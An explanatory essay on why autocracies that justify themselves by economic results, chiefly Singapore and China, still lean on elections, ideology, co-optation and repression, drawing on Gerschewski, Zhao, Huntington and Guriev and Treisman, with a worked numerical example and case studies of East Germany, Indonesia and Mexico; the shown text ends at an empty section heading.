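# Why governments that justify themselves by results still rely on elections, ideology, co-optation and repression

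## What performance legitimacy means and what else keeps a regime in power

Performance legitimacy is the belief that a government has the right to rule because of what it delivers, such as economic growth, public order and public services. Governments can also base their right to rule on elections, tradition or a shared creed. Writers most often apply the term to Singapore and China, whose governments have presided over rapid growth and cite it as a reason to stay in charge. But Singapore's ruling party also fights regular elections on terms that favour it, and China's leaders promote nationalism, consult the public on some questions and punish organised opposition. It is hard to tell whether a government with good results needs these other things or merely finds them useful, partly because people use "legitimacy", "support" and "stability" interchangeably.

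### Legitimacy, support and results

Moral philosophers usually call a government legitimate if it has the right to rule. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, called a government legitimate if the people it governs believe it has that right, whether or not they are correct. His usage lets a researcher ask how legitimate a dictatorship is without approving of it. The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski builds on Weber in *Legitimacy in Autocracies* (2018). People regard a ruler as legitimate when they see the ruler's claim to rule as justified and obey because they feel they ought to. When a ruler relies on power alone, people do what the ruler wants whatever they think of that claim.

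Some theorists argue that "legitimate autocracy" is a contradiction, since people under coercion cannot confer a right to rule on anyone. Gerschewski grants that "legitimation" is a less demanding term than "legitimacy". It means what rulers do to produce belief in their right to rule, through propaganda, schooling, public services or a well-run sporting event. Even great effort may win them very little legitimacy.

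It is hard to tell from outside whether people who act in support of a regime think it legitimate. Gerschewski sorts citizens by what they think of a regime and how they behave towards it. One group, the opportunists, help keep a regime in power by acting in its favour while privately rejecting it. The example comes from Lisa Wedeen's study of Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, where people behaved as if they revered the president. Calm and a long-lived government are therefore weak evidence of legitimacy of any kind.

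*Politics of Legitimacy*, a 2026 book on the Chinese state by the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, distinguishes three grounds on which the belief can rest. Ideological legitimacy rests on values that the state upholds, and can also draw on a founding story or a national identity. Procedural legitimacy rests on recognised ways of choosing rulers and making decisions, with regular competitive elections as the standard case. Performance legitimacy rests on the state's capacity to provide public goods. These are ideal types, pure forms that help analysts describe actual states, all of which are mixed. Hearn (2018), in *The Idea of Competition in Dingxin Zhao's The Confucian-Legalist State*, traces the scheme to Weber, who listed traditional, charismatic and legal-rational authority. Zhao regroups those under ideology and procedure and adds performance.

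Zhao (2017), in *合法性的政治*, the earlier Chinese edition of the book, explains that people expect different things of the state depending on the ground of its legitimacy. Where people share the state's ideology, the state can get a great deal done, but it runs a high risk of leading the country in the wrong direction. Where they accept its procedures, politics is orderly, but even a terrible decision or leader counts as legitimate if the proper steps were followed. Where they value the state for what it provides, they treat it as an instrument, and it must keep satisfying a demanding public to stay in power. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that success, as well as failure, weakens such a regime.

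Elizabeth Perry, who studies Chinese politics at Harvard, doubts that results produce legitimacy at all. In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, a draft from before the Communist Party's 2017 congress, she argues that people may approve of leaders and their programmes without granting them a moral right to rule. Weber wanted to know why some regimes keep their people's acceptance when things go badly, and support that depends on good outcomes cannot explain that. The objection is serious, but it does not rule out the term, because someone can sincerely believe that whoever governs well has the right to govern. Perry's essay mentions one such belief in a conditional right, the Mandate of Heaven, the old Chinese idea that tied a ruler's legitimacy to concern for the people's welfare. Her argument does show a problem with the evidence, since high approval in a year of fast growth could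 equally come from citizens who believe in that conditional right or from citizens who just like the growth.

The American political scientist David Easton drew a related distinction in the 1960s. Specific support is approval that depends on recent benefits. Diffuse support is loyalty that outlasts a bad period, which Easton described as "a reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will". Easton returned to the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), after other researchers had tried to measure it, and cited work by E. N. Muller in which good performance and belief in a regime's legitimacy were correlated. If good performance causes that belief, a long run of good results might build diffuse support, and a ruler who had delivered for decades could keep that support for a while after results worsened.

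Recent evidence for such a store of credit is thin. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, used 29 waves of a German survey that put the same questions to the same people between October 2016 and October 2024. Their eight measures ranged from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. Specific support fluctuated more than diffuse support, as Easton would have predicted. But the measures behaved like points on one scale, and a change in any of them tended to predict later changes in the others, so the pattern was not simply one of satisfaction falling first and loyalty later. When people's satisfaction dropped, having been more satisfied beforehand did little to protect their loyalty. Germany is an established democracy, so the finding may not carry over to Singapore or China, but it is a reason not to assume that forty years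 of growth leave a reserve of goodwill.

### Three pillars, three threats

A regime can also last for reasons that have little to do with what the public believes. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) reviewed several decades of research on autocracies and concluded that they survive through legitimation, repression and co-optation. Each guards against a different source of collapse.

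| Pillar | Threat | Typical means | Why people go along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | Ordinary citizens stop complying or rise up | Growth, order and welfare; appeals to ideology, religion, nation or leader | They think the regime right, or at least tolerable |
| Repression | Opponents organise resistance | Arrests, bans, harassment, surveillance, loss of jobs or schooling | Fear |
| Co-optation | Members of the elite break away | Offices, seats in parliament, contracts, patronage | They gain more by staying in |

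Results are only part of the first row. Gerschewski counts them as specific support, and puts ideology, nationalism, religion and a leader's charisma under diffuse support. Gerschewski also explains how the pillars strengthen one another, and illustrates the framework but says it still needs a systematic test.

Gerschewski defines repression by actual or threatened physical sanctions, but also counts quieter measures, such as surveillance and the denial of jobs. For Singapore and China, it works better to define repression more widely, as making opposition harder or riskier through force, law, surveillance or censorship. Co-optation means binding potential rivals or useful groups to the ruler with offices, money or influence. Gerschewski confines it to elites, above all in business and the army, and treats benefits for the wider population as specific support. In practice, co-optation and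 specific support overlap. A new school is a result, but if new schools go only to districts that voted for the ruling party, they are also a form of co-optation.

Elections belong in more than one row. In the 2013 article, Gerschewski treats them as co-optation and notes that they show national leaders how loyal and competent regional and local officeholders are. The later article groups voting with oaths and mass rallies as public acts by which people confer legitimacy on those in power. *Elections Under Authoritarianism*, a research review by Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009), found that scholars credit elections with all of these functions and several others. Members of the elite may accept a vote as a fairer way to share out posts than appointment from above. Rules on who may stand split the opposition into insiders with something to lose and outsiders who cannot win seats. The results show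 the ruler where opponents live, so the ruler can punish those places or buy them off. A crushing victory signals to wavering members of the elite that defection is hopeless. Simply holding a multiparty vote lets the ruler claim popular consent.

More than 80 per cent of authoritarian regimes now hold legislative or executive elections, according to Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2024), in *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*. Their mathematical model separates a ruler's strength (the ability to coerce) from a ruler's popularity (how satisfied citizens are). Rulers know their own strength, but information about their popularity is scattered among citizens. The model assumes only that an election, even a rigged one, reveals some of that information. The five uses of elections that earlier scholars had proposed follow from this assumption as special cases: gathering information,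 signalling, sharing power among the elite, co-optation and a peaceful exit from office. Which one applies depends on how strong and how popular people believe the ruler to be. A ruler whom everyone believes to be weak and unpopular does better to hold no election and keep the unpopularity hidden.

The same logic gives a ruler with excellent results a reason to hold a vote. A government can learn from growth figures how the economy did, but very little about whether anyone is grateful. Good Authority's *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* argues that elections strengthen autocrats over the long run but often set off protests or coups around polling day.

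Elections, ideology, co-optation and repression, taken together, are the supports: whatever supplements results in keeping a government in power.

### Singapore and China

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, when the island was a self-governing British territory, and led it to independence in 1965. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister until 1990, and Lawrence Wong, the fourth prime minister, took office in 2024. The party justifies its rule by pointing to Singapore's growth from a trading port into a country with one of the highest incomes in the world, to public housing for most of the population, and to low crime and little corruption. Opposition parties compete under electoral rules they did not help write. Leventoğlu and colleagues cite Singapore as an example of authoritarian elections, though its government would reject that label.

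The Chinese Communist Party has ruled mainland China since 1949, and Xi Jinping has led it since 2012. Citizens vote in some local elections but not for national leaders. The party claims credit for the growth that followed the market reforms of the late 1970s, for lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, for China's larger place in the world, and for keeping order. Perry notes that the leadership justifies heavy spending on surveillance and security, which it calls "stability maintenance", as protection against a return to the turmoil of earlier decades, such as the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976.

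### What it would mean for results to stand alone

The claim that a government depends on its results alone can mean three things, and it may be true of a regime in one sense but false in another.

1. The sole-claim test: the ruler offers no reason for ruling except results.
2. The survival test: the regime would outlast a serious failure of results without help from any other support.
3. The visibility test: citizens can see the results and judge them without elections, propaganda or censorship shaping what they see.

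The sole-claim test is the easiest to apply, because rulers make their claims in public. The V-Dem Institute, which compiles data on political regimes, sorts these claims into ideological, personalist, rational-legal and performance-based types, and El-Menshawy, in *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying*, observes that regimes generally combine appeals to performance with appeals to identity. China's leaders fail the test. In 2015 Wang Qishan, who then ran the party's anti-corruption campaign, told foreign visitors that the party's legitimacy came from history and from the will and choice of the people. Perry notes that he did not mention performance. Still, the test covers only legitimation, and a party may depend on growth or on the police whatever it claims in public.

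The survival test checks whether a regime depends on performance legitimacy, and it is much harder to run. A regime that survives a recession with its police, censors and party organisation intact has not passed, since any of these may have kept it in power. To pass, it would have to survive poor results without any of them, supported only by goodwill from earlier results. The test therefore shows whether specific support can turn into diffuse support, and whether enough of it does. Perry suspects that even a large store of goodwill runs out unless something replenishes it. No government has an interest in running this experiment, so the evidence has to come from comparing regimes that met similar failures with different supports in place.

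The visibility test concerns whether people can see the results they are judging. Hearn describes Zhao's performance legitimacy as resting on benefits that people can see they gain. A job, a flat or a safe street is visible to anyone who has one. Most citizens learn about the national growth rate, the burden of a policy on people in another province, and how well a different government might have done only through newspapers, schools and screens. Guriev and Treisman (2019) contrast the twentieth-century dictators who ruled by terror and ideology with a newer kind, who manipulate information mainly to convince citizens of their competence. A ruler of the newer kind could easily pass the sole-claim test by talking about nothing but competence, yet fail the visibility test completely. Competitive elections may help voters judge results better, because an opposition that hopes to win has good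 reason to find and publicise the government's failures. In that case the results still count for a great deal, but their credibility depends partly on the election.

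## Theories of why results alone make an unstable basis for rule

### The performance dilemma

Between 1974 and 1990, at least thirty countries changed from dictatorship to democracy. Huntington's *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991) lists five causes, two of which concern results. One is failure, because much of the world had come to accept democratic values and dictators had little besides results to justify their rule when the economy collapsed or the army lost a war. The other is economic growth. The worldwide boom of the 1960s raised living standards, spread education and enlarged the urban middle class, and educated people with some money tend to want a say in government. Political scientists call this combination the performance dilemma, in which a ruler who relies on results for legitimacy loses it by failing and also, more slowly, by succeeding.

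Huntington thought that growth mattered most to democratization at middle incomes. Poor countries seldom become democratic and most rich ones already are, so transitions cluster in between, in what he called a "political transition zone". A dictatorship that delivers the development it promised therefore moves its country into the income range where dictatorships most often end. South Korea and Taiwan opened up politically in the late 1980s after decades of rapid growth. By Huntington's account, rapid growth in China in the same years led students, intellectuals and the urban middle class to demand reform. The party leadership responded with ideology, in the form of a doctrine that a country at China's stage of development needed authoritarian rule, and in June 1989 with violent repression.

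A government can also weaken its claim to rule by keeping its promises. One that took power to end hunger has a strong case while people remember being hungry, but their grandchildren are more likely to compare it with the government next door, or with the one they would like to have. In *Economic Legitimation in a New Era*, Eaton and Hasmath (2020) similarly argue, drawing on research from China and the post-Soviet countries, that growth and rising incomes alone cannot sustain a regime's legitimacy in the long run, partly because the standard by which citizens judge the economy keeps changing.

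The dilemma can explain a regime's fall as the result of failure after a recession or of success after a boom, so it is of limited use as a theory without some account of when to expect each. Huntington's comparison with democracies is easier to check, because it implies that the same shock will have different effects under different institutions.

### Blaming the government and keeping the system

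Voters in a democracy who are angry about a recession can replace the government. Huntington argued that they therefore blame the politicians in office rather than the system, and that replacing the government helps to renew the system. Citizens of a one-party state cannot vote their rulers out, so anger at the rulers easily becomes anger at the system.

Democracies are only partly protected. Huntington wrote that a long failure to provide prosperity, justice or order could undermine them too, and some did collapse in the Great Depression, though most survived. But with one or two possible exceptions, neither a popular vote nor a popular revolt has ended a democracy. The people who ended democracies usually already held power or were close to it, as army officers or as elected leaders who declared an emergency.

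East Asia's dominant-party systems fall in between. In 1990 Japan, Malaysia and Singapore all held elections that the same party or coalition always won. Goh Chok Tong, later Singapore's second prime minister, had spoken approvingly in the 1980s of a system in which "the mainstream is returned all the time". These countries had grown faster than any others since the 1960s. Huntington argued that if growth of 8 per cent a year gave way to unemployment and inflation, discontent would probably turn into protests and riots, because voting the ruling party out would amount to a revolution. The government would then be tempted to suppress the unrest. He left open whether such a system could survive a long downturn.

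Japan's ruling Liberal Democrats have since lost office, in 1993 and again in 2009, after the boom had ended, and the constitution stayed in place. But Japan had the fairest electoral competition in Huntington's group. Huntington placed Singapore much nearer the authoritarian end, so Japan's experience is a poor guide to what a slump would do there.

### Promises that people can check

In a 2009 article quoted in *Performance Legitimacy*, an essay in the student journal The Politic, Zhao calls performance legitimacy "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises". Zhao argues that breaking such a promise immediately sets off a political crisis. People can check whether a ruler has delivered promised jobs, cheaper flats or a growth rate, whereas a promise of salvation or a classless society has no date, and believers can treat hardship as a step towards it.

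Zhao contrasts this with China under Mao Zedong. The party's programmes brought economic disaster, yet Zhao believes it remained highly legitimate because people accepted suffering as the price of a better future. It is hard to know how many did, since the state punished dissent severely and some of the apparent faith may have been the outward conformity that Gerschewski attributes to opportunists. The case does show that a regime with a strong ideology and security apparatus can survive terrible results.

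The Politic also reports an argument by the political scientist Yuchao Zhu that better government can make performance legitimacy harder to maintain. As officials become more open and accountable, citizens see more of their mistakes, so each further improvement earns less credit. The visibility test requires a government to help citizens judge its results, but this also makes its failures easier to find.

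Zhao's argument is somewhat weaker if rulers can change their promises. They can set low targets, or talk about order when growth slows. They can also correct a policy before the damage spreads. *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* attributes China's success partly to the state's ability to change course when earlier policies had bad side effects. A ruler who depends on results has a strong reason to make such corrections, so the dependence may improve the results. But corrections help little against a shock that no policy can fix in time, such as a worldwide slump.

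### Competence that citizens cannot see

Huntington and Zhao mostly write as if the public can see how well a government is doing, although Huntington mentioned in passing that an "electronic dictatorship" might one day justify itself by manipulating information. Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, built a mathematical model of rulers who do this. Its players are a ruler, a small informed elite with access to independent media, and the general public. The ruler and the elite know whether the ruler is competent, but the public has to work it out from state propaganda, whatever the elite reports, and its own living standards, which depend on luck as well as competence.

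If citizens decide that the ruler is too likely to be incompetent, they revolt and get a new one, who may be no better. Revolt is costly, so they put up with a ruler who seems somewhat worse than the probable replacement. They stay quiet as long as

b ≥ a − K/β

where b is the probability they give to the ruler being competent, a is the probability that a replacement would be, K is the cost of a revolt to each citizen, and β is the value of having a competent ruler in future.

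An incompetent ruler can pay for more convincing propaganda, censor the elite's messages, buy the elite's silence, or equip the police. With stronger police, belief in the ruler's competence must fall further before people revolt. All of these measures cost money that would otherwise go to public services or lower taxes, and citizens notice when they are worse off. Competent rulers need none of them, because the evidence already favours them.

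An incompetent ruler can survive if the economy has a good year. A competent ruler would let the public enjoy the whole gain, but an incompetent one gives the public only what it would have had in a bad year and spends the difference on propaganda and on keeping the elite quiet. Citizens then see modest living standards, hear official assurances that the causes lie abroad, and get no bad news from the elite, so they cannot tell whether their ruler is competent but unlucky or incompetent but lucky. In a bad year, an incompetent ruler has nothing to spare and falls.

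The deception works only if good years are not too much better than bad ones. When the gap is wide, citizens know that a lucky but incompetent ruler could have bought a lot of propaganda, so they discount the good news and revolt anyway.

Censorship and buying off the elite can substitute for each other, so an incompetent ruler in the model combines propaganda with one or the other. Where both would work, buying off the elite gives the better chance of survival. Guriev and Treisman contrast Iran, which in 2013 had some of the world's tightest internet controls, with Morocco, whose royal family has long preferred patronage to confrontation. Provided that force is not too cheap, rulers use violence against the general public only after the other methods have failed, so the public tends to see its use as a sign that the ruler is incompetent.

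In the model, a ruler can survive on results alone. In one equilibrium, a competent ruler stays in power through good years and bad without any propaganda, censorship or bribes. In another, citizens insist on the living standards of a good year, and even a competent ruler loses power the first time bad luck lowers them. Citizens in the model care only about living standards and the quality of future rulers, so it leaves out loyalty to a nation, a creed or a set of rules, which might keep a ruler in power through bad years.

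Guriev and Treisman (2020), in *A theory of informational autocracy*, connect the model to economic development. Rulers rely mainly on open violence where the informed elite is small. As the elite grows, manipulating information works better, and once the elite is too large to bribe or censor, democracy replaces autocracy. This gives a more exact mechanism for Huntington's point about growth, because schooling and a modern economy enlarge the elite that the ruler has to keep silent.

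Some evidence fits this theory. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2018) examines leaders of non-democracies who stayed in office for at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 58 per cent presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took office in the 2000s. The fall was steeper when Guriev and Treisman excluded rulers who had faced civil wars or major insurgencies. In the Gallup World Poll, highly educated people in authoritarian states were more critical of their government than other citizens, the reverse of the pattern in democracies. But Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that human rights pressure and new technology may also have deterred visible violence, so the decline does not show that manipulation took its place.

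### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Citizens put the probability that their government is competent at 0.70. A competent government has a good year with probability 0.8, and an incompetent one with probability 0.4. Citizens revolt if their estimate that the government is competent falls below 0.5. The formula above gives this threshold if a replacement also has a 0.70 chance of being competent and K/β is 0.20.

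A bad year then follows. The probability that the government is competent and has a bad year is 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability that it is incompetent and has a bad year is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. The belief that it is competent therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.18), or about 0.44. A second bad year lowers it to about 0.21.

One bad year is therefore fatal, and even under a competent government one year in five is bad. If a reserve of loyalty lowers the revolt threshold to 0.4, the government survives the first bad year but falls in the second. Stronger police could have the same effect through fear. If they raised K/β from 0.20 to 0.30, the threshold would also fall to 0.4, and someone who knew only that the government had survived could not tell whether loyalty or fear had saved it.

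Suppose next that the government hides half of its bad years by reporting them as good, and that citizens know it does this but not in which years. An incompetent government now admits a bad year with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, so citizens catch it half as often. But good reports are also weaker evidence of competence, because a competent government issues one with probability 0.9 and an incompetent government with probability 0.7. One good report raises citizens' belief that the government is competent to only 0.75, whereas an honest report would have raised it to 0.82.

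| What citizens are told | Belief if all reports are honest | Belief if half of bad years are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One good year | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| One bad year | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Two bad years | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Five good years | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Five good years, then two bad | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Five good years, then four bad | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The difference grows with time. After five good years honestly reported, it takes four bad ones in a row to bring citizens' belief in the government below 0.5. After five good reports that citizens know may be false, two bad ones are enough. Censorship means failures are exposed less often, but it also leaves the government with less credit when they are, and a competent government that censors loses credit it had earned.

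### How the supports depend on one another

In the example, loyalty and fear are interchangeable ways to lower a threshold. Gerschewski argues that legitimation, repression and co-optation interact, and that some combinations are more stable than others. A regime that co-opts ambitious people deprives the opposition of leaders and of a rival ideology. Repression makes it riskier for anyone else to take their place. Members of the elite are easier to win over when the public thinks the regime is legitimate.

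Legitimation and repression are the weakest pair. A popular government has fewer opponents to repress, but violence can reduce its support, which creates more opponents and a reason for more violence. Studies have variously found that repression reduces dissent, increases it, or has no effect. An ideology can justify harsh measures by presenting the victims as enemies. A government that claims only to deliver prosperity and order lacks this justification, and Gerschewski suggests that hard repression may be incompatible with such a claim.

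In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski distinguishes two ways of holding power. An over-politicising regime turns private matters into political ones and mobilises its people against an enemy, whose existence it uses to justify repression. A de-politicising regime tries to keep its people passive by offering material well-being and security and keeping contentious questions out of politics. In a 2013 article, Gerschewski expected over-politicising regimes to combine ideology with both hard and soft repression and to co-opt the elite through formal bodies such as a party. De-politicising regimes would rely on results, quieter repression and patronage. The book tests the theory on forty-five East Asian autocracies since the Second World War.

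On this account, a regime that justifies itself by results still has supports, though they are less conspicuous than those of a regime built on ideology. Gerschewski does not claim that a regime without one of the stable combinations will necessarily collapse.

Most supports also need a continuous supply of money and power. Gerschewski compares the ruler to a performer spinning plates, which fall when the performer stops. A deep recession reduces the money for public services, police and patronage at the same time. Rulers face a similar problem in Guriev and Treisman's account, since propaganda, bribes and policing come out of the same budget as living standards. Supports that a government funds from growth therefore offer it little protection when growth ends.

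### Whether long success could be enough

Long success might still turn specific support into diffuse support, if people who have done well under a government stop judging it by its recent results and bring up their children to trust it.

Gerschewski describes a process that could turn gratitude for results into loyalty. Belief in a regime's right to rule can reinforce itself, because each new believer makes it easier to persuade the next and harder for any alternative to spread. But he considers such processes much rarer than ones that need constant effort from outside. His example is *Juche*, North Korea's official ideology, which spread from 1955 onwards while the state was building a dense network of prison camps and surveillance. The example concerns an ideology backed by force and does not show that change from gratitude to loyalty.

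Guriev and Treisman also find that a ruler's reputation for competence can grow with time in office, even while living standards fall, because citizens who keep receiving good signals reasonably raise their opinion of the ruler. The worked example shows the same effect, since five good years allow the government to survive three bad ones. But evidence can still reverse this belief in the ruler's competence. In their model, one report of incompetence from the elite can destroy a reputation, however long the ruler has held it, because the elite cannot convincingly accuse a competent ruler of incompetence. A successor also begins with only an average reputation, unless people credit the party or the system of government for past results.

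The Institutional Revolutionary Party governed Mexico for decades, but the country's economic growth did not last. Gerschewski, drawing on a study by Beatriz Magaloni, writes that the party gained public support when the economy grew, and that younger voters, who had not known the years of economic stability, removed it in 2000. Older voters seem to have been loyal because of past results, but they did not pass enough of that loyalty on to their children. During its long decline, the party could rely on patronage as well as goodwill. East Germany's government, which came to rely more heavily on its economic record in the 1970s and then could not deliver, had even less goodwill.

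Dictators who survive their first few years are less likely to be overthrown later. In Guriev and Treisman's explanation, the public's opinion of the ruler improves over time, but they also mention two explanations that don't depend on growing loyalty. Rulers may use their early years to concentrate power, or weak rulers may fall first and leave the strong ones in the data.

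## Whether any regime in the comparative data survived on results alone

In Guriev and Treisman's model, a competent ruler can stay in power on results alone. Researchers comparing large numbers of regimes can look for a real ruler who has done so, but they have mostly collected evidence on what rulers claim and which regimes last.

### What rulers claim

Von Soest and Grauvogel (2017), in *Identity, procedures and performance*, surveyed specialists on 98 countries that had an undemocratic or only partly democratic regime at some point between 1991 and 2010. They wrote to about 800 people and received 276 completed questionnaires. Each specialist scored, from zero to five, how heavily the country's most recent such regime relied on each of six claims to rule.

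Von Soest and Grauvogel then sorted the regimes by how open their elections were. Closed regimes do not choose their leaders through multi-candidate national elections. In hegemonic regimes the winner takes at least 70 per cent of the votes or seats, and in competitive regimes the winner takes less. Electoral democracies hold broadly free elections but do not fully guarantee civil liberties and the rule of law.

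| Claim | Closed (22 regimes) | Hegemonic (19) | Competitive (37) | Electoral democracy (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: welfare, security, stability | 3.48 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.01 |
| Procedures: elections, laws, orderly succession | 2.98 | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.41 |
| Founding myth: the rulers built or freed the state | 3.65 | 3.18 | 2.59 | 2.84 |
| Ideology, including nationalism and religion | 3.38 | 2.91 | 2.55 | 2.27 |
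| The leader's person or lineage | 3.14 | 3.41 | 2.70 | 2.15 |
| The country's international role | 2.17 | 2.50 | 1.79 | 1.45 |

Nearly all rulers claim to deliver results. Across the three authoritarian types, the average score for performance varies by 0.36 points, about half as much as for any other claim. But performance is the strongest claim only in hegemonic regimes. Closed regimes rely more on their founding myth, and competitive regimes on their procedures. Because these are averages, some regime could have claimed only results, but the typical authoritarian ruler makes several claims and gives most of them similar weight.

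Von Soest and Grauvogel think rulers combine claims to legitimacy because one claim can make up for the weakness of another. Their earlier paper on the same survey, *How Do Non-Democratic Regimes Claim Legitimacy?* (2015), looked at twelve post-Soviet states. Rulers there most often presented themselves as guardians of people's living standards. They also cited their election victories, however flawed the vote, and appealed to the nation, the founding of the state and the leader's personal qualities. The last three appeals were strongest in Central Asia.

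A government can claim to perform well even when it does not. Turkmenistan's government boasted that it was the only one in the world to supply water and electricity free of charge, while it rationed both. Even real economic success helps a regime's claim only if people see the regime as its cause, one specialist on China told von Soest and Grauvogel. A government that wants credit for growth therefore has to persuade people that it caused the growth, and it needs newspapers or schools to do so.

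The survey measures what rulers claim, and the specialists may have given higher scores to regimes because they had lasted. But the scores don't follow length of rule closely. Some short-lived regimes, such as those in Thailand and Haiti, scored high on several claims, and Azerbaijan's long-lived regime scored low. For every country except Singapore, at least two respondents were reasonably confident of their answers. About a fifth of the specialists said they could not tell how far people in their country accepted the regime. Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Claiming the right to rule*, have since produced similar ratings for 183 countries from 1900 to 2019, but these also cover only claims.

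### Which regimes last

Many studies of survival look at one institution at a time. In *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, Gandhi and Przeworski (2007) examined every authoritarian ruler in power between 1946 and 1996. Those whose legislatures included political parties tended to last longer. Gandhi and Przeworski argue that a ruler who needs outsiders' cooperation, or fears their rebellion, can give them a stake in the ruler's survival by giving them seats in the legislature.

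*Authoritarian institutions and regime survival*, which draws on data from 108 countries since 1946, supports the view that legislatures help authoritarian regimes survive, but not that parties do. An authoritarian party can protect its members' interests after a change to democracy, so they have less reason to resist one. Elections can also work either way. In *Autocratic Elections*, Knutsen, Nygård and Wig argue that they help autocrats in the long run by increasing the capacity for co-optation and repression, but are dangerous around polling day because they give the opposition an occasion to gather.

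These studies show that co-optation and elections can affect how long a ruler lasts, but they do not compare those effects with the effect of results. Gerschewski's three pillars (legitimation, repression and co-optation) allow that comparison, because results count as part of legitimation. Lueders and Croissant (2014), in *Wahlen, Strategien autokratischer Herrschaftssicherung und das Überleben autokratischer Regierungen*, tested which pillars made governments less likely to lose, using up to 265 elections held in 68 hegemonic and competitive regimes between 1990 and 2009.

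In hegemonic regimes, co-optation and hard repression lowered the chance of defeat. Soft repression (quieter measures such as harassment and restrictions on organising) raised it. Legitimation had no statistically significant effect. In competitive regimes, legitimation, co-optation and repression together could not explain who won.

Taken at face value, this finding counts against both the pillars and the view that results keep governments in office. Several political scientists disputed what the test had measured. Lueders and Croissant used protest to measure legitimation in most of their models, although they knew it was an imperfect measure. Gerschewski (2017), in *Die drei Säulen und das Überleben elektoraler Autokratien*, objected that people can protest only when repression loosens, so protest reflects both legitimation and repression. If the absence of protest counts as legitimacy,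 every regime counts as legitimate until protests begin.

Steffen Kailitz and Dag Tanneberg questioned the study's choice of outcome. As Gerschewski recounts their 2015 reply, a government that faces an election it could lose is already near the end of a chain of escalation, and its pillars must have weakened before the election became a real contest. The state of the pillars on polling day may then explain little about who wins, even if their earlier decay explains why there was a contest. Lueders and Croissant answered that they had only meant to explain elections in electoral autocracies. That is a fair defence of their study, but it means their result does little to explain why autocracies in general survive.

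Schneider and Maerz (2017), in *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies*, reanalyzed the same elections using qualitative comparative analysis. A regression estimates how much one factor matters when the others stay the same. Qualitative comparative analysis instead treats each regime as a combination of conditions and identifies the combinations that nearly always go with a given outcome. It then drops any condition that makes no difference. For example, if regimes with patronage and quiet repression survived with or without an ideology, the method would drop ideology from that combination.

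No single pillar mattered on its own. Schneider and Maerz found two combinations of pillars that went with a government's survival, which they called rigid and adaptive authoritarianism. They were much less successful at explaining defeat. The adaptive type comes closest to rule by results. Gerschewski writes that, like his own de-politicising type, it combines a strong emphasis on performance with soft repression. But it also includes formal co-optation, through bodies such as parties and parliaments, and an appeal to ideas. Maerz later compared 62 regimes and found five combinations that accompany survival. One is labelled "performance-dependent", but it also relies on more than performance.

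*A Systematic Test*, a chapter of Gerschewski's *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* (2023), applied the same kind of analysis to the book's 45 East Asian autocracies and found support for both over-politicising and de-politicising rule. Soft repression was the most important condition for stability, and it contributed to more than one combination. As Gerschewski had expected, regimes that relied on results were stable only if they avoided hard repression. The stable ones still used coercion, but in forms that fewer people would notice or resent.

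Singapore is the book's model of de-politicising rule, and China after Mao fits neither of its two types well. The analysis accounts for about 70 per cent of the stability in the sample. Two of its four combinations apply to only one country each, and one of those describes a regime that survived through repression without legitimation.

The political scientist Kurt Weyland, in a review of Gerschewski's book, suspects that it overstates the role of ordinary citizens. A dictator may need to convince only the regime's own staff, who can then force everyone else to obey. Elite splits and coups bring down far more autocracies than popular uprisings do. Weyland is also struck by how often these regimes fall, especially the de-politicising ones. If that is right, regimes that rely on results are fragile even when they also use patronage and quiet repression.

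### Governments that failed

East Germany's communists first claimed the right to rule as builders of an anti-fascist state on the way to communism. In the 1970s and 1980s, under Erich Honecker, welfare policy became the main source of their legitimacy. Yet according to *Legitimation, Repression und Kooptation in der DDR*, the system was never stable without considerable repression. The economy had disappointed people for years before 1989, but that year the regime's ability to coerce weakened. Hungary opened its border with Austria, so East Germans could leave. The Soviet Union would not send troops to rescue the government. In October the police in Leipzig let a crowd of some 70,000 march past, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

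Indonesia's President Suharto took power in the mid-1960s and presided over three decades of rapid growth, supported by the army and an efficient election organisation, Golkar. An assembly full of supporters re-elected him unopposed in March 1998, but the Asian financial crisis had already struck, and the economy shrank by about 13 per cent that year. Suharto resigned in May after student protests, deadly riots in Jakarta and the refusal of ministers to serve in a new cabinet. Thirty years of growth had not built enough loyalty to keep him in office through one disastrous year, even with his other supports in place. Some of those supports failed along with the economy, since ministers and party leaders had less reason to stay loyal to a president who could no longer reward them.

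Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held on for much longer after its results failed. The party and its forerunners had governed since 1929. A debt crisis ended the long boom in 1982 and a currency crisis followed in 1994, yet the party kept the presidency until 2000. It could still rely on patronage. The Loop's *Political institutions in authoritarian regimes may look democratic* describes how unions that backed the party received health care, subsidised housing and pensions that other people could not get. The party also had elections, which von Soest and Grauvogel's specialists named as its main procedural claim to legitimacy. It lost power only after reforms in the 1990s gave an independent body control of the vote. Mexico therefore fits Kailitz and Tanneberg's sequence, in which the pillars weaken first, elections become real contests and defeat comes last.

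Indonesia's government fell within a year of its slump, while Mexico's lasted eighteen years after its boom ended. Poor economic results endangered both governments but did not determine how long each survived. Patronage and managed elections seem to have kept Mexico's government in power for those years. Other differences between the countries could also explain the gap, especially that Indonesia's slump was much deeper.

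### Governments that succeeded and opened up

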